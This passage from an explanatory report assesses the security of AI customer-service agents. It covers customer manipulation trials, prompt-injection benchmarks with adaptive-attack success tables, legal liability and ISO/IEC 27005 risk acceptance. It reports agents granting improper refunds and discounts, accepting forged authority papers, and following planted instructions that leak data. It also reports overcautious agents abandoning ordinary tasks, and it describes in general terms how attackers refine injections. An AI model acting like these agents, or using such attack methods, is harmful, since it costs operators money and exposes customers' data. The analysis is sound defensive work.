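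The experiment used two kinds of customer. The plain customer asked for something the policy forbade, without any strategy. The strategic customer was a group of cooperating models, called CRAFT, which read the policy, planned a false account that would fit it and withheld facts that would lead to a refusal. Each customer attempted all 20 tasks four times. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both agent and customer, the plain customer succeeded in 42.5% of runs and the strategic one in 70.0%. The plain customer succeeded at least once on 12 tasks, and the strategic one on 17.

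The plain customer got what the policy forbade in more than 40% of runs, which is alarming in itself. The strategic customer's average doesn't show how much the tasks varied in difficulty. He failed at three of the 20 tasks in all four runs.

General-purpose attacks did much worse than CRAFT. A well-known jailbreak succeeded in 35.0% of runs, less often than simply asking, and emotional appeals succeeded in 50.0%. Removing the component that analysed the policy lowered CRAFT's success rate to 55.0%. An airline that tested its agent only against a standard list of jailbreaks would therefore learn little about what a customer who had read the fare rules could achieve.

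The retail results were better. For 30 retail tasks, the researchers added a rule that the agent must authenticate the customer before any sensitive action. The GPT-4o agent never broke this rule with the plain customer and broke it in three of 120 runs (2.5%) with the strategic one. An agent using the open model Qwen2.5-70B broke it in 18.3% of runs with the plain customer and 31.7% with the strategic one. The two sets of tasks differ in too many ways to compare strictly, but a rule that requires a single step is probably easier to follow than one that requires judging who qualifies for what.

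Nakash and colleagues also tried three simple defences. The most effective repeated the relevant parts of the policy to the agent before each of its replies. Telling the agent that the policy outranked the customer's wishes helped less. Averaged over five models, the strategic customer still succeeded on more than 80% of tasks against the best defence when given four runs.

This was a small test in a synthetic setting, and the models are now old. CRAFT had the full policy document, which a real customer may not have. But CRAFT carried nothing over between runs, whereas a persistent customer would remember what had nearly worked.

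Newer tests give no sign that the problem has gone away. In the DTap tests, attacks optimised for financial fraud succeeded in 95.0% of cases against agents using either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.2. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, ran 100 scripts of profit-seeking customers across ten service domains and five models. Success depended heavily on the domain, and airline support was the easiest to exploit, so a retailer cannot simply adopt another industry's figure.

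An honest customer can also cause an agent to fail. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, searched for behaviors that make a customer harder to serve without changing his legitimate goal, such as revealing information late. They limited the search to 20 trial conversations per task. On the τ-bench retail tasks, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 58.8% of tasks on a single try with a standard simulated customer and 38.4% with a difficult one. Its chance of succeeding four times out of four fell from 32% to 10%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they report a fall of up to 62% in this second measure. These figures measure how well the agent serves customers with legitimate requests, so they are little evidence about theft, which a retailer needs to test for separately.

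Making an agent stricter does not automatically help, because the same agent can give in to dishonest customers and also turn away honest ones who can prove their case. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) examined agents that made decisions about users on simulated shopping and discussion sites. Agents that had decided correctly often reversed themselves after a deceptive appeal. When they had decided wrongly and the user supplied valid evidence, three of the models almost never fully corrected the mistake, and a fourth did so in 11.1% of cases.

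### People against a shop-running agent

People improvise in ways that simulated customers, which follow a design, do not. The best-documented trial with people began in 2025, when the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with staff over the messaging service Slack. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that employees persuaded it to issue numerous discount codes, used them to lower prices it had already quoted, and got some items free, including a tungsten cube. When one employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests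 for harmful instructions, so its resistance to that kind of misuse did not extend to pressure for discounts.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a constant view of what each item had cost. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to enforce financial discipline. Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), found that discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the revenue entirely. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Both agents used the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks they had the same blind spots. Making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more.

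Another explanation for the fall in discounts is that Anthropic's staff, by the company's account, had begun to tire of asking for them, largely because they had moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. A failure rate measured on live customers can fall because attackers want something else, so a lower rate alone does not show that the agent has improved.

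The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a later three-week trial in which Anthropic gave nearly 70 journalists access to Claudius. The first version followed its rules strictly while only a handful of people were talking to it. Then one reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it to hold a two-hour giveaway, and a colleague got every price set to zero by citing a made-up company rule. Claudius started with $1,000 and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

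The second version had a better model and another agent, Cash, as its supervisor, and for a while it resisted pressure from customers. The same reporter then returned with forged board papers that suspended Cash's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius told Cash that the papers looked fabricated, and Cash at first demanded confirmation from the supposed board members. After the two agents discussed it further, Cash accepted the papers and everything was free again. Recognising the forgery did not prevent this, because nothing outside the two models stopped them from changing the prices.

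The newsroom was an unusually harsh setting. The journalists were competing to break the agent, had no fear of punishment, and used a model with fewer safeguards than Anthropic gives its ordinary users. In the first version, a person had to approve each purchase, so someone also went along with Claudius buying the PlayStation 5. Most shops will never face 70 such people at once, but one can be enough to exploit a public agent.

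Later agents have done better in front of reporters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a trial in which about 25 staff at the magazine Fortune tried to break Vendo, another agent from Andon Labs. Vendo refused to supply firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff. It coped less well with the volume of requests, losing track of several orders and recording items as bought when they were not. A test on ordinary traffic can find accidental failures of this kind. The trial is encouraging evidence about forged letters, but Lichtenberg does not report how long anyone persisted, which matters because the newsroom's second Claudius also resisted at first.

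### Reports from public chatbots

Evidence from live services is plentiful but varies greatly in quality. Fast Company reports that between late 2025 and early 2026 users got Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to answer questions unrelated to shopping. Researchers got it to list places to obtain dangerous chemicals, and Reddit users claimed to have free access to the general-purpose model behind it. The security firm Lasso warned about the processing costs. The misuse involved no improper refunds and each reply cost little, so a criterion based only on improper payments would miss this loss.

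Similar stories about two restaurant chains were probably false. Posts claiming that McDonald's support assistant would debug computer code drew 1.6 million views. An unnamed source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that McDonald's believed the screenshots were fraudulent. In March 2026 a Chipotle spokeswoman said that a nearly identical post about its chatbot was Photoshopped and that the chatbot did not use generative AI. Chipotle's denial is stronger because a named person made it and gave a checkable reason. A viral screenshot is weak evidence of a flaw, but thousands of people may still look for one after seeing it.

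Bug bounties, which many companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws, are better evidence. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that De Ceukelaire's work on support agents earned more than $50,000 in bounties in a few weekends. In one example, an agent mistook the attacker's text for an earlier approval by company staff, which led to a $4,200 refund. He also got around identity checks and limits on guessing security codes. Some attacks reached other customers' data, so customers were sometimes victims too.

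The bounties are evidence that these weaknesses were real, since a company has little reason to pay for an imaginary flaw. They do not show how common such weaknesses are. The write-up comes from Intigriti, a bug bounty company of which De Ceukelaire is a founding member, and it does not say how many agents he tried and failed to exploit. It does show that a skilled person could find valuable flaws quickly and without automated scanning tools.

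### Who pays when a chatbot promises too much

When a chatbot misleads an honest customer, the company may have to bear the loss. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) recounts the best-known ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

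Moffatt had asked an honest question and believed the answer, so the ruling does not settle what a company owes to someone who manipulated its chatbot. General legal principles favour the company. In common-law countries, a person who claims compensation for a careless misstatement usually has to show that it was reasonable to rely on it, and a buyer usually cannot enforce an offer he knew was a mistake. In 2023, a user manipulated a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a $76,000 car for one dollar, but he could hardly have claimed that he took the price seriously. Forging a document to obtain a refund may well be a crime.

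These principles help less when the concession is plausible. Shops sometimes offer large discounts, and the dealership in Toronto honoured an offer about C$7,000 higher than it said it had intended. A careful manipulator can ask for an amount that an honest customer might also have received, and the company then has to prove from the transcript that he knew the offer was a mistake.

The company is in a weaker position if the agent has already paid the customer. A customer who has only a promise has to sue to enforce it, but after a payment the company has to find the customer and recover the money.

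### Identifying, limiting and pursuing customers

A retailer might reply that it can trace its customers, unlike anonymous hackers, because refunds go to a bank card and parcels go to an address. It can close an account, refuse future orders and call the police, and these measures have kept dishonest returns tolerable in ordinary shops. This is a good reply for large sums, because a person who takes £8,000 of goods by deception has left a delivery address, and the prospect of being caught will deter many others.

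Customers are harder to hold accountable while they search for an input that makes the agent fail. Many shops let visitors chat before they log in, so a customer can test stories about an imaginary order without giving a name. He only has to identify himself once he knows what works, and the retailer's records may then show one short, polite conversation that ended in a refund.

How well a limit on each customer works depends on how hard it is to get a new identity. In the earlier example, an attacker used a failing input 300 times and took £27,000. If the retailer had allowed only one refund request per account, and new accounts cost £2 each, he would have spent £600 on 300 accounts and still kept £26,400. A limit tied to something harder to replace, such as a bank card or a delivery address, would hinder him more, but it would also affect households that share one.

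Small sums are a problem even when the retailer knows who took them, because recovering £40 through a court costs more than £40 in staff time. If somebody posts a working input online and 1,000 people use it once each, the retailer loses £40,000, even though no customer has exceeded a limit or taken enough to be worth pursuing.

Identification also fails if the agent decides who the customer is. De Ceukelaire's attacks on identity checks made a stranger look like an account holder, and in such a case the retailer's records would identify the victim instead of the attacker. A check in a separate system, which the agent cannot waive, removes that weakness, but it does not stop a customer who proves his real identity and then lies about the parcel.

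## Instructions hidden in content and what attack tests measure

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into content that an agent will read later, such as a web page, an email or a product review, to divert it from its user's task. Unlike a dishonest customer, the attacker doesn't have to talk to the agent. The victim is often the user, who asked for something ordinary and may never learn what happened.

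The attack works because a language model receives its operator's rules, the user's request and the text that its tools return as one sequence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that only special markers separate these parts, and that the model processes them all through the same mechanism. Developers train models to give the operator and the user priority over text from elsewhere, which makes a model less likely to obey a planted instruction but does not rule it out.

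Suppose the retailer's refund agent looks up product reviews to see whether other buyers reported the same defect. Anyone can post a review, so an attacker could post one containing instructions to email a customer's address and order history to a stranger. If the agent reads this review in 2,000 conversations a month and obeys it in 1% of them, a single review exposes the data of 20 customers a month. Honest customers' conversations now determine R in the formula for attack losses, the number of times a failing input is used. Account limits and identity checks do not hinder the attacker, because every account involved belongs to a victim. A page on the open web can reach the agents of many companies in the same way.

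When a customer asks for something improper, the agent only has to refuse. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent finds an instruction planted in a page, it should ignore the instruction and still finish the user's task using the rest of the page. An agent that stops work at the first suspicious sentence blocks the attack, but anyone can then disable it by posting a review that contains such a sentence. A test therefore has to count completed tasks as well as successful attacks. In one of the paper's experiments, training a small open model to resist injections cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 40.21% to 15.46%.

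Planted instructions are already common enough to collect in bulk. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drew on pages that a browser agent in public use had read between September 2025 and September 2026. A classifier and a text search picked out about 1.1 million different suspicious pages, and a vote among three language models identified working instructions to an agent on 58,036 of them, or about 5%. That percentage does not apply to the web as a whole, because the pages had already been selected as suspicious.

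### Fixed and revised injections

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks that do not change in response to the agent. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses the agent's responses to revise the text after each failure. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study, that the static attacks in the early benchmarks had stopped working on new models by mid-2025. But Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defences that had reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of them, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

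Those defences are now old, but Chen and colleagues, who work at Perplexity and at Purdue and Rutgers universities, found a similar gap on newer models. They took 1,024 tasks from their collection, each with a web page, a user's request, an injection and an attacker's goal. Most of the injections came from live websites. They first ran each injection unchanged. If it failed, one language model analysed the agent's actions, another rewrote the injection, and the researchers reset the environment and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. A separate check determined whether the agent had met the attacker's goal. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the attack succeeded.

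| Model behind the agent | As found | After up to 64 attempts | State-changing goals, after revision | Answer-only goals, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05 | 30.66 | 7.90 | 40.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 65.23 | 28.52 | 81.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 78.81 | 59.45 | 86.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93 | 92.87 | 83.51 | 96.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00 | 93.55 | 82.13 | 98.00 |
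| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93 | 95.02 | 90.03 | 96.86 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59 | 95.41 | 91.41 | 97.00 |

The static test understates the risk and ranks the models wrongly. On the original injections, the open model Kimi K2 looks more than three times as safe as Claude Sonnet 5. After the injections were revised, attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 three times as often as against Claude Sonnet 5, so a buyer who relied on the static test would have chosen the weaker model.

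On 284 of the 1,024 tasks (27.73%), the attack eventually succeeded against all seven agents, although the program had tuned its text to each one separately. Results on the other tasks varied by model, so a retailer can gain a good deal by choosing its model carefully.

The word "adaptive" in a test report needs checking because researchers use it in two ways. As He and colleagues note, machine-learning researchers have often used it for an attacker who knows which defence is in place, whereas security researchers mean one who refines an attack by repeatedly trying it on the target. A test can meet the first definition but not the second if the attacker knows the defence but gets only one try.

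### How able the attacker is, and what he can store

Chen and colleagues varied the agent but kept the attacker the same, while Kurakin and colleagues varied both. Kurakin's team built 100 scenarios in which a user asks for one thing and the attacker wants the agent to make a single, unrelated tool call. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record blood-pressure readings in a health log. The attack counts as successful only if the agent calls the right tool with nearly all the right details.

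The attacker was a group of 16 agents running on the same model. They worked in eight teams and shared notes and a list of the best attempts so far. Each agent had 20 attempts per scenario, for a total of 320. Kurakin and colleagues report resistance after k attempts, meaning the percentage of scenarios in which none of the first k attempts succeeded. The table shows it for a weaker attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and for the strongest, Gemini 4 Argon.

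| Defending model | 150 attempts by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 320 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios when any of the three Flash models attacked it. By the rule of three, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 3%. A separate comparison in the same study found 96.7% to 100% resistance against a set of weaker attackers that included open models. When Argon attacked itself, resistance fell to 87% after 150 attempts and 66% at the full budget. A tester who stopped at 150 attempts would have missed 21 of the 34 scenarios that Argon eventually broke. With only 100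 scenarios, the true resistance rate at the full budget could be anywhere from about 56% to 75%.

The defending model did not change between the 100% and the 87%, but somebody used a better model to attack it. A test result can therefore go out of date even if the agent stays the same, and the owner would see no sign of this in the agent's behaviour.

Hofer and colleagues saw the same effect on a smaller scale. They attacked OpenAI's GPT-5 with texts meant to work across many tasks. The attacks succeeded in 0.4% of trials when the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them and in 4.7% when GPT-5 wrote them.

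Attackers also succeed more often when they keep a record of what worked. In another experiment, Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the defender and gave the attacking agents an empty file of strategies. When Argon attacked and the file stayed empty, the defender resisted in 35% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the system added each new kind of success to the file for use in later scenarios, resistance fell to 5%. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, a weaker attacker, the same change cut resistance from 91% to 61%. A ready-made file, which the researchers had compiled by attacking an older Gemini model, barely changed resistance to Argon (34%) but lowered resistance to the weaker attacker to 73%.

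An attacker who has robbed one shop's agent can use what they learned against the next shop's. The usual reading of a scenario test misses this because it treats each scenario as a separate trial.

### What counts as a success

The two right-hand columns of the first table separate attacks by goal. Answer-only goals involve distorting what the agent tells its user, such as making it recommend a particular product. State-changing goals require an action, such as sending a message or altering a file. After revision, attacks on GPT-5.5 achieved 81.43% of answer-only goals and 28.52% of state-changing goals. The second figure is more relevant to a refund agent, and the first to an agent that only summarises pages. Judging from the percentages, answer-only goals made up roughly two thirds of the tasks, so they dominate the combined rate.

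Attack success rates also depend on how harmful the attacker's goal is. Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless goals because they wanted to test whether a model keeps to its user's instructions, and a model that falls for an injection may still refuse an obviously harmful act. Their rates are therefore probably higher than the rates for open theft. An improper refund falls somewhere between harmless goals and open theft, since it looks much like a proper refund. Kurakin and colleagues also say that harmless steps can combine into a harmful whole.

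*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The competition set a stricter condition for success, since an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no trace of it in the agent's final reply to the user. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust.

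The concealment condition makes sense because a victim who notices nothing won't raise the alarm, but it lowers the attack success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply hid the action in only about half of those. If the action is a payment, the money is gone whether or not the reply hides it, so the retailer would need the 16% figure.

The same results look much worse when counted by scenario. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted (35.1%), although only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or about 320 per scenario. If every scenario had been equally hard and had received equal attention, the simple attempt formula would predict success in about 80% of them. The actual figure of 35.1% suggests that some scenarios were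 much harder than others, although participants could also choose where to spend their time. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts until the competition closed.

Hofer and colleagues' results on GPT-5 show the same gap between success per trial and success at least once per pairing. For each of 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, they made four separate attempts to construct an attack and tried each resulting text six times. The best method succeeded in 4.7% of trials and at least once in 30% of pairings.

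Tests of whether a model can recognise an injection don't measure whether it will follow one. Chen and colleagues had fifteen models classify pages as clean or attacked, and separately had them carry out a user's task on the same pages. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had correctly flagged the page in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages. This is far above the 2.05% in the first table, probably because a language model judged whether the agent had followed the injection at all, while the first table counts only attack goals that the agent fully met.

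A separate detector could screen pages before the agent reads them, but false alarms would be a problem. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models at this task, wrongly flagged between 13.82% and 15.10% of clean pages, depending on the format. An agent that reads 1,000 clean pages a day would lose about 140 of them. A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained for this task wrongly flagged between 1.35% and 7.40%. They trained it on pages from the same collection as the test pages, so it may do worse on pages from elsewhere.

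### Attacks on one model that work on another

An attacker rarely knows which model he is facing, so it matters whether an attack that works on one model also works on others. Attacks carry over well from strong models to weak ones but badly in the other direction. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

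One participant contributed a family of nearly identical attack texts that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness lies in how developers train models to follow instructions, and call for defences in the system around the model. They also warn that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, so the results may overstate how well attacks transfer between models.

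Hofer and colleagues built attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model whose inner workings an attacker can inspect, and replayed them on other models. The attacks kept much of their effectiveness on larger Qwen models but succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gives some grounds for optimism, because attackers cannot rely on developing this kind of attack on a free model and then using it against a leading one. The automated search that did better against GPT-5 needed access to GPT-5 itself.

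The newest models now also resist the competition's attacks. Kurakin and colleagues, citing Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, write that these attacks succeed less than 1% of the time when testers replay them on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They describe human attack testing as close to saturation, meaning that its results barely distinguish the best models any more.

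This is real progress, since many attackers will copy old texts instead of developing new ones. But the test used fixed attacks, and Dziemian and colleagues had given each developer the attacks on its own models to help it improve them. One would therefore hope for a low score on the same attacks a few months later. In a different test, where attackers could still revise their text, attacks on Argon succeeded in a third of the scenarios.

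Anthropic's own reports are consistent with this. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, the company that organised the competition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than its predecessor's on every injection test it covers, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products. Anthropic also claimed that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injection better than before. Chen and colleagues provide some outside support for that claim, since Sonnet 5 was the most robust of their seven models after revision, although attacks still succeeded on 30.66% of tasks.

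Outsiders disagree about how to read these reports. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards block injections less effectively than before and that Anthropic put this bad news beneath a reassuring headline. Both accounts could be true if the model improved on one test and did worse on another.

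A figure from the same report shows why it matters whether a success rate counts scenarios or single attempts. According to a vendor's blog, Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on Mythos 5 as a coding agent succeeded at a rate of 0.41%, against 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is very robust. If it is the share of single attempts that succeeded, and all scenarios are equally hard, then at least one attempt succeeded in about 56% of scenarios.

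### Thousands of attacks that are nearly the same

Developers and vendors often report how many attacks an agent has faced. A study by He and colleagues tested whether more attacks lead to a better defence. They ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies on 40 new tasks, using three methods that were new to both. Against the most successful of these methods, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 47.5% of tasks, while the copy trained on the smaller one failed on 27.5%.

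The likely reason is that once an attack program finds something that works, it earns its reward by repeating it. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so a program can satisfy them by rephrasing the same attack. He and colleagues grouped the attacks by how they work instead of how they are worded, and checked how well each collection accounted for attacks from an unrelated source. On this measure, both collections stopped improving early, even as the programs added more attacks. A model trained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist only a few underlying attacks.

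The evidence is suggestive but thin. In three of four set-ups, which combined two small models with two training methods, the larger collection gave the weaker defence, with 19 failed tasks against 11 for the smaller collection, 11 against 10, and 8 against 6. In the fourth, it did slightly better, with 5 against 6. Only the first difference is large, and it is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Zorz (2026) adds in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the percentages describe tasks known to be vulnerable.

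*AutoPI* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers added machine-generated attacks to a model's training. The attacks clustered on two templates, and adding them raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. The paper also notes that a benchmark's success rate is an average over the techniques in the benchmark, so it does not measure weakness to any others. It recommends that testers report which techniques they covered alongside the success rate.

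As a remedy, He and colleagues built a program that gives the attacker an extra reward when a successful attack works in a new way, then trains the agent on the resulting, more varied attacks. When attackers could revise their text about 250 times, attacks on agents trained this way succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks. Zero successes on 40 tasks is still consistent with a true rate as high as about 7%, but these rates are well below those for the earlier programs. The hardened version of Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original.

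A report of 7,132 successful attacks, all since fixed, may include many variations of the same kind of attack, just as the retailer's own 30,000 test conversations came from 300 scripts. The retailer would learn more by asking how many different kinds of attack the testers found, and whether they were still finding new kinds when they stopped.

### Attempts and feedback outside the laboratory

Laboratory attackers have advantages that a stranger lacks. Participants in the competition saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to get the agent to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, and say the rates do not indicate how often attacks happen in practice. Kurakin and colleagues' attackers received a score after every attempt, showing how close they had come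 to succeeding.

An attacker who plants a review in an online shop gets almost none of this. He learns that the attack worked if a customer's data arrives in his inbox. If nothing arrives, the agent may have resisted, or it may never have read the review. Sixty-four well-informed revisions could take months under those conditions, and each failed version stays on the page or in a log where the retailer might find it.

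But the attacker may not have to practise on the retailer's customers. If anyone can use the target product, such as a browser assistant, he can open an account, act as the user, plant text on his own page and watch what happens as often as he likes. For such products the laboratory conditions are fairly realistic, unless the provider notices hundreds of similar injections from one account. The attack also takes little computing. Each search for a text that would work across many tasks took Hofer and colleagues an average of 2.4 hours on a single graphics processor.

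The retailer's own agent is harder to practice attacks on, because a stranger does not know its instructions or tools. He would have to learn what he could as a customer and build an imitation, and an attack that works on the imitation may fail on the real agent. Hofer and colleagues' best attack on GPT-5 worked on new tasks in the kinds of setting where it was developed, but never in a travel-booking setting they had held back for testing.

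Attackers may also struggle to get access to a strong attacking model. Google DeepMind's researchers ran Argon without its safety classifiers, which an outsider normally can't switch off. Some models also refuse such work. In one of Hofer and colleagues' tests, refusals left 37% of the proposed injections empty, although a change in the set-up cut this to 2%. But attackers can still use open models, which nobody can withdraw. With 150 attempts, two of these models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each broke about 3% of scenarios when attacking Argon and about 90% when attacking the older Gemini 3.6 Flash.

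Those results come from models tested without the filters used in a commercial service, and they cover only the agent's next step after it reads the planted text. Kurakin and colleagues also ran a small test with Google's external defences switched on, using a different set of 80 scenarios, GLM-5.3 as the attacker and Gemini 3.6 Flash as the defender. The attacker succeeded in 6 of the 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. An older public attack program succeeded in 2. Both the scenarios and the number of attempts differ from the main experiment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the defences.

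Chen and colleagues ran a set of mostly real injections unchanged, and these succeeded 0.49% to 4.00% of the time. This is the best evidence of what real attackers have achieved, and it suggests that few of the writers had tuned their text to these models. Most of the pages entered the sample through a classifier, so the best-hidden injections are the most likely to be missing. Attackers will also put in more effort as agents gain access to payments and private data.

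Both rates can be useful if the retailer keeps them separate. The rate for unrevised injections is a reasonable guide to the risk from stray text that nobody aimed at its agent. For an attacker who tests and revises an attack first, the retailer needs the success rate after many revised attempts and the rate at which a finished attack works again. In the competition, attacks on the Claude and GPT models succeeded at least half the time when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model. In the planted-review example, a 50% success rate over 2,000 readings would expose 1,000 customers in a month instead of 20. If the retailer removed the review after ten readings, about five customers would have their data exposed. A rule outside the model that allowed emails only to the address on the order would stop the leak whatever the attack's success rate.

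## How security risk is accepted under ISO/IEC 27005

Attack tests measure how often attacks on an agent succeed, but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The international standard ISO/IEC 27005 sets out how organisations can make that decision in information security. The current edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), helps organisations meet the risk requirements of ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security management systems.

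An assessor who follows ISO/IEC 27005 estimates a likelihood for deliberate acts as well as for accidents, but uses different evidence for deliberate acts. It is therefore too simple to say, as people sometimes do, that safety engineers estimate probabilities while security specialists look for weaknesses.

### From criteria to acceptance

The organisation first sets its risk acceptance criteria (clause 6.4.2). It does this during preparation, so it should know what it will tolerate before it sees how a particular project scores. ISO/IEC define risk criteria broadly, as the terms of reference for judging how significant a risk is, and an organisation can derive them from its own objectives, laws or other standards. The retailer's limit of one improper refund in 10,000 conversations would qualify as a criterion, but it would not be enough on its own.

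The organisation then looks for risks (clause 7.2.1). The 2022 edition introduced the risk scenario, a sequence or combination of events that leads from an initial cause to an unwanted consequence. It also distinguishes two ways of finding risks. In an asset-based search, the organisation starts from what it wants to protect, such as the retailer's customer records, and works out how each item could be harmed. In an event-based search, it starts from what might happen, such as a customer seeking a refund he isn't owed, and works out how he would try to get it. The first is more likely to find the planted review that leaks addresses, and the second is more likely to find the man who haggles for an hour.

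Both kinds of search can find accidents as well as attacks. ISO/IEC 27005 divides the sources of risk into human, environmental and technical, and a human source can be intentional or unintentional. The same process would therefore cover the Toronto chatbot's error and the British customer who bargained his way to an 80% discount.

The assessor then analyses the risks (7.3) by estimating the consequences and likelihood of each scenario and combining them into a level of risk. The organisation compares these levels with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first (7.4).

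Treatment (clause 8) means changing a risk or knowingly keeping it. The retailer could avoid the risk by not giving the agent a payment tool, reduce it by training the agent to resist manipulation or capping the size of refunds, share the loss with an insurer, or keep the risk as it is. According to an independent summary of the standard, *ISO/IEC 27005:2022*, the treatment clause concentrates on security controls and barely mentions avoidance, sharing or acceptance. This is unfortunate for anyone assessing an agent, because the simplest way to deal with a dangerous tool is often not to connect it.

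After treatment, the organisation checks whether the remaining risk, called residual risk, is acceptable. If it isn't, the organisation can treat the risk further or return to the assessment, perhaps with a wider scope or more expert help. The process ends when the risk owners approve the treatment plan (8.6.2) and accept the residual risk (8.6.3). A risk owner is a person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage the risk. For the refund agent, the risk owner should probably be the manager whose budget pays for the refunds, not the developer who built the agent.

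Residual risk can include risks that nobody has identified, so the risk owner may be accepting more than the risks listed. The decision can be revisited, because accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. ISO/IEC added the word "temporary" to the definition of risk retention when it adopted that definition from an older ISO vocabulary.

### How to estimate the likelihood of a deliberate act

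ISO/IEC 27005 defines likelihood as the "chance of something happening". An assessor may measure or judge it, and express it in numbers or words. The standard uses "likelihood" rather than "probability" because English speakers often understand "probability" in a narrow mathematical sense.

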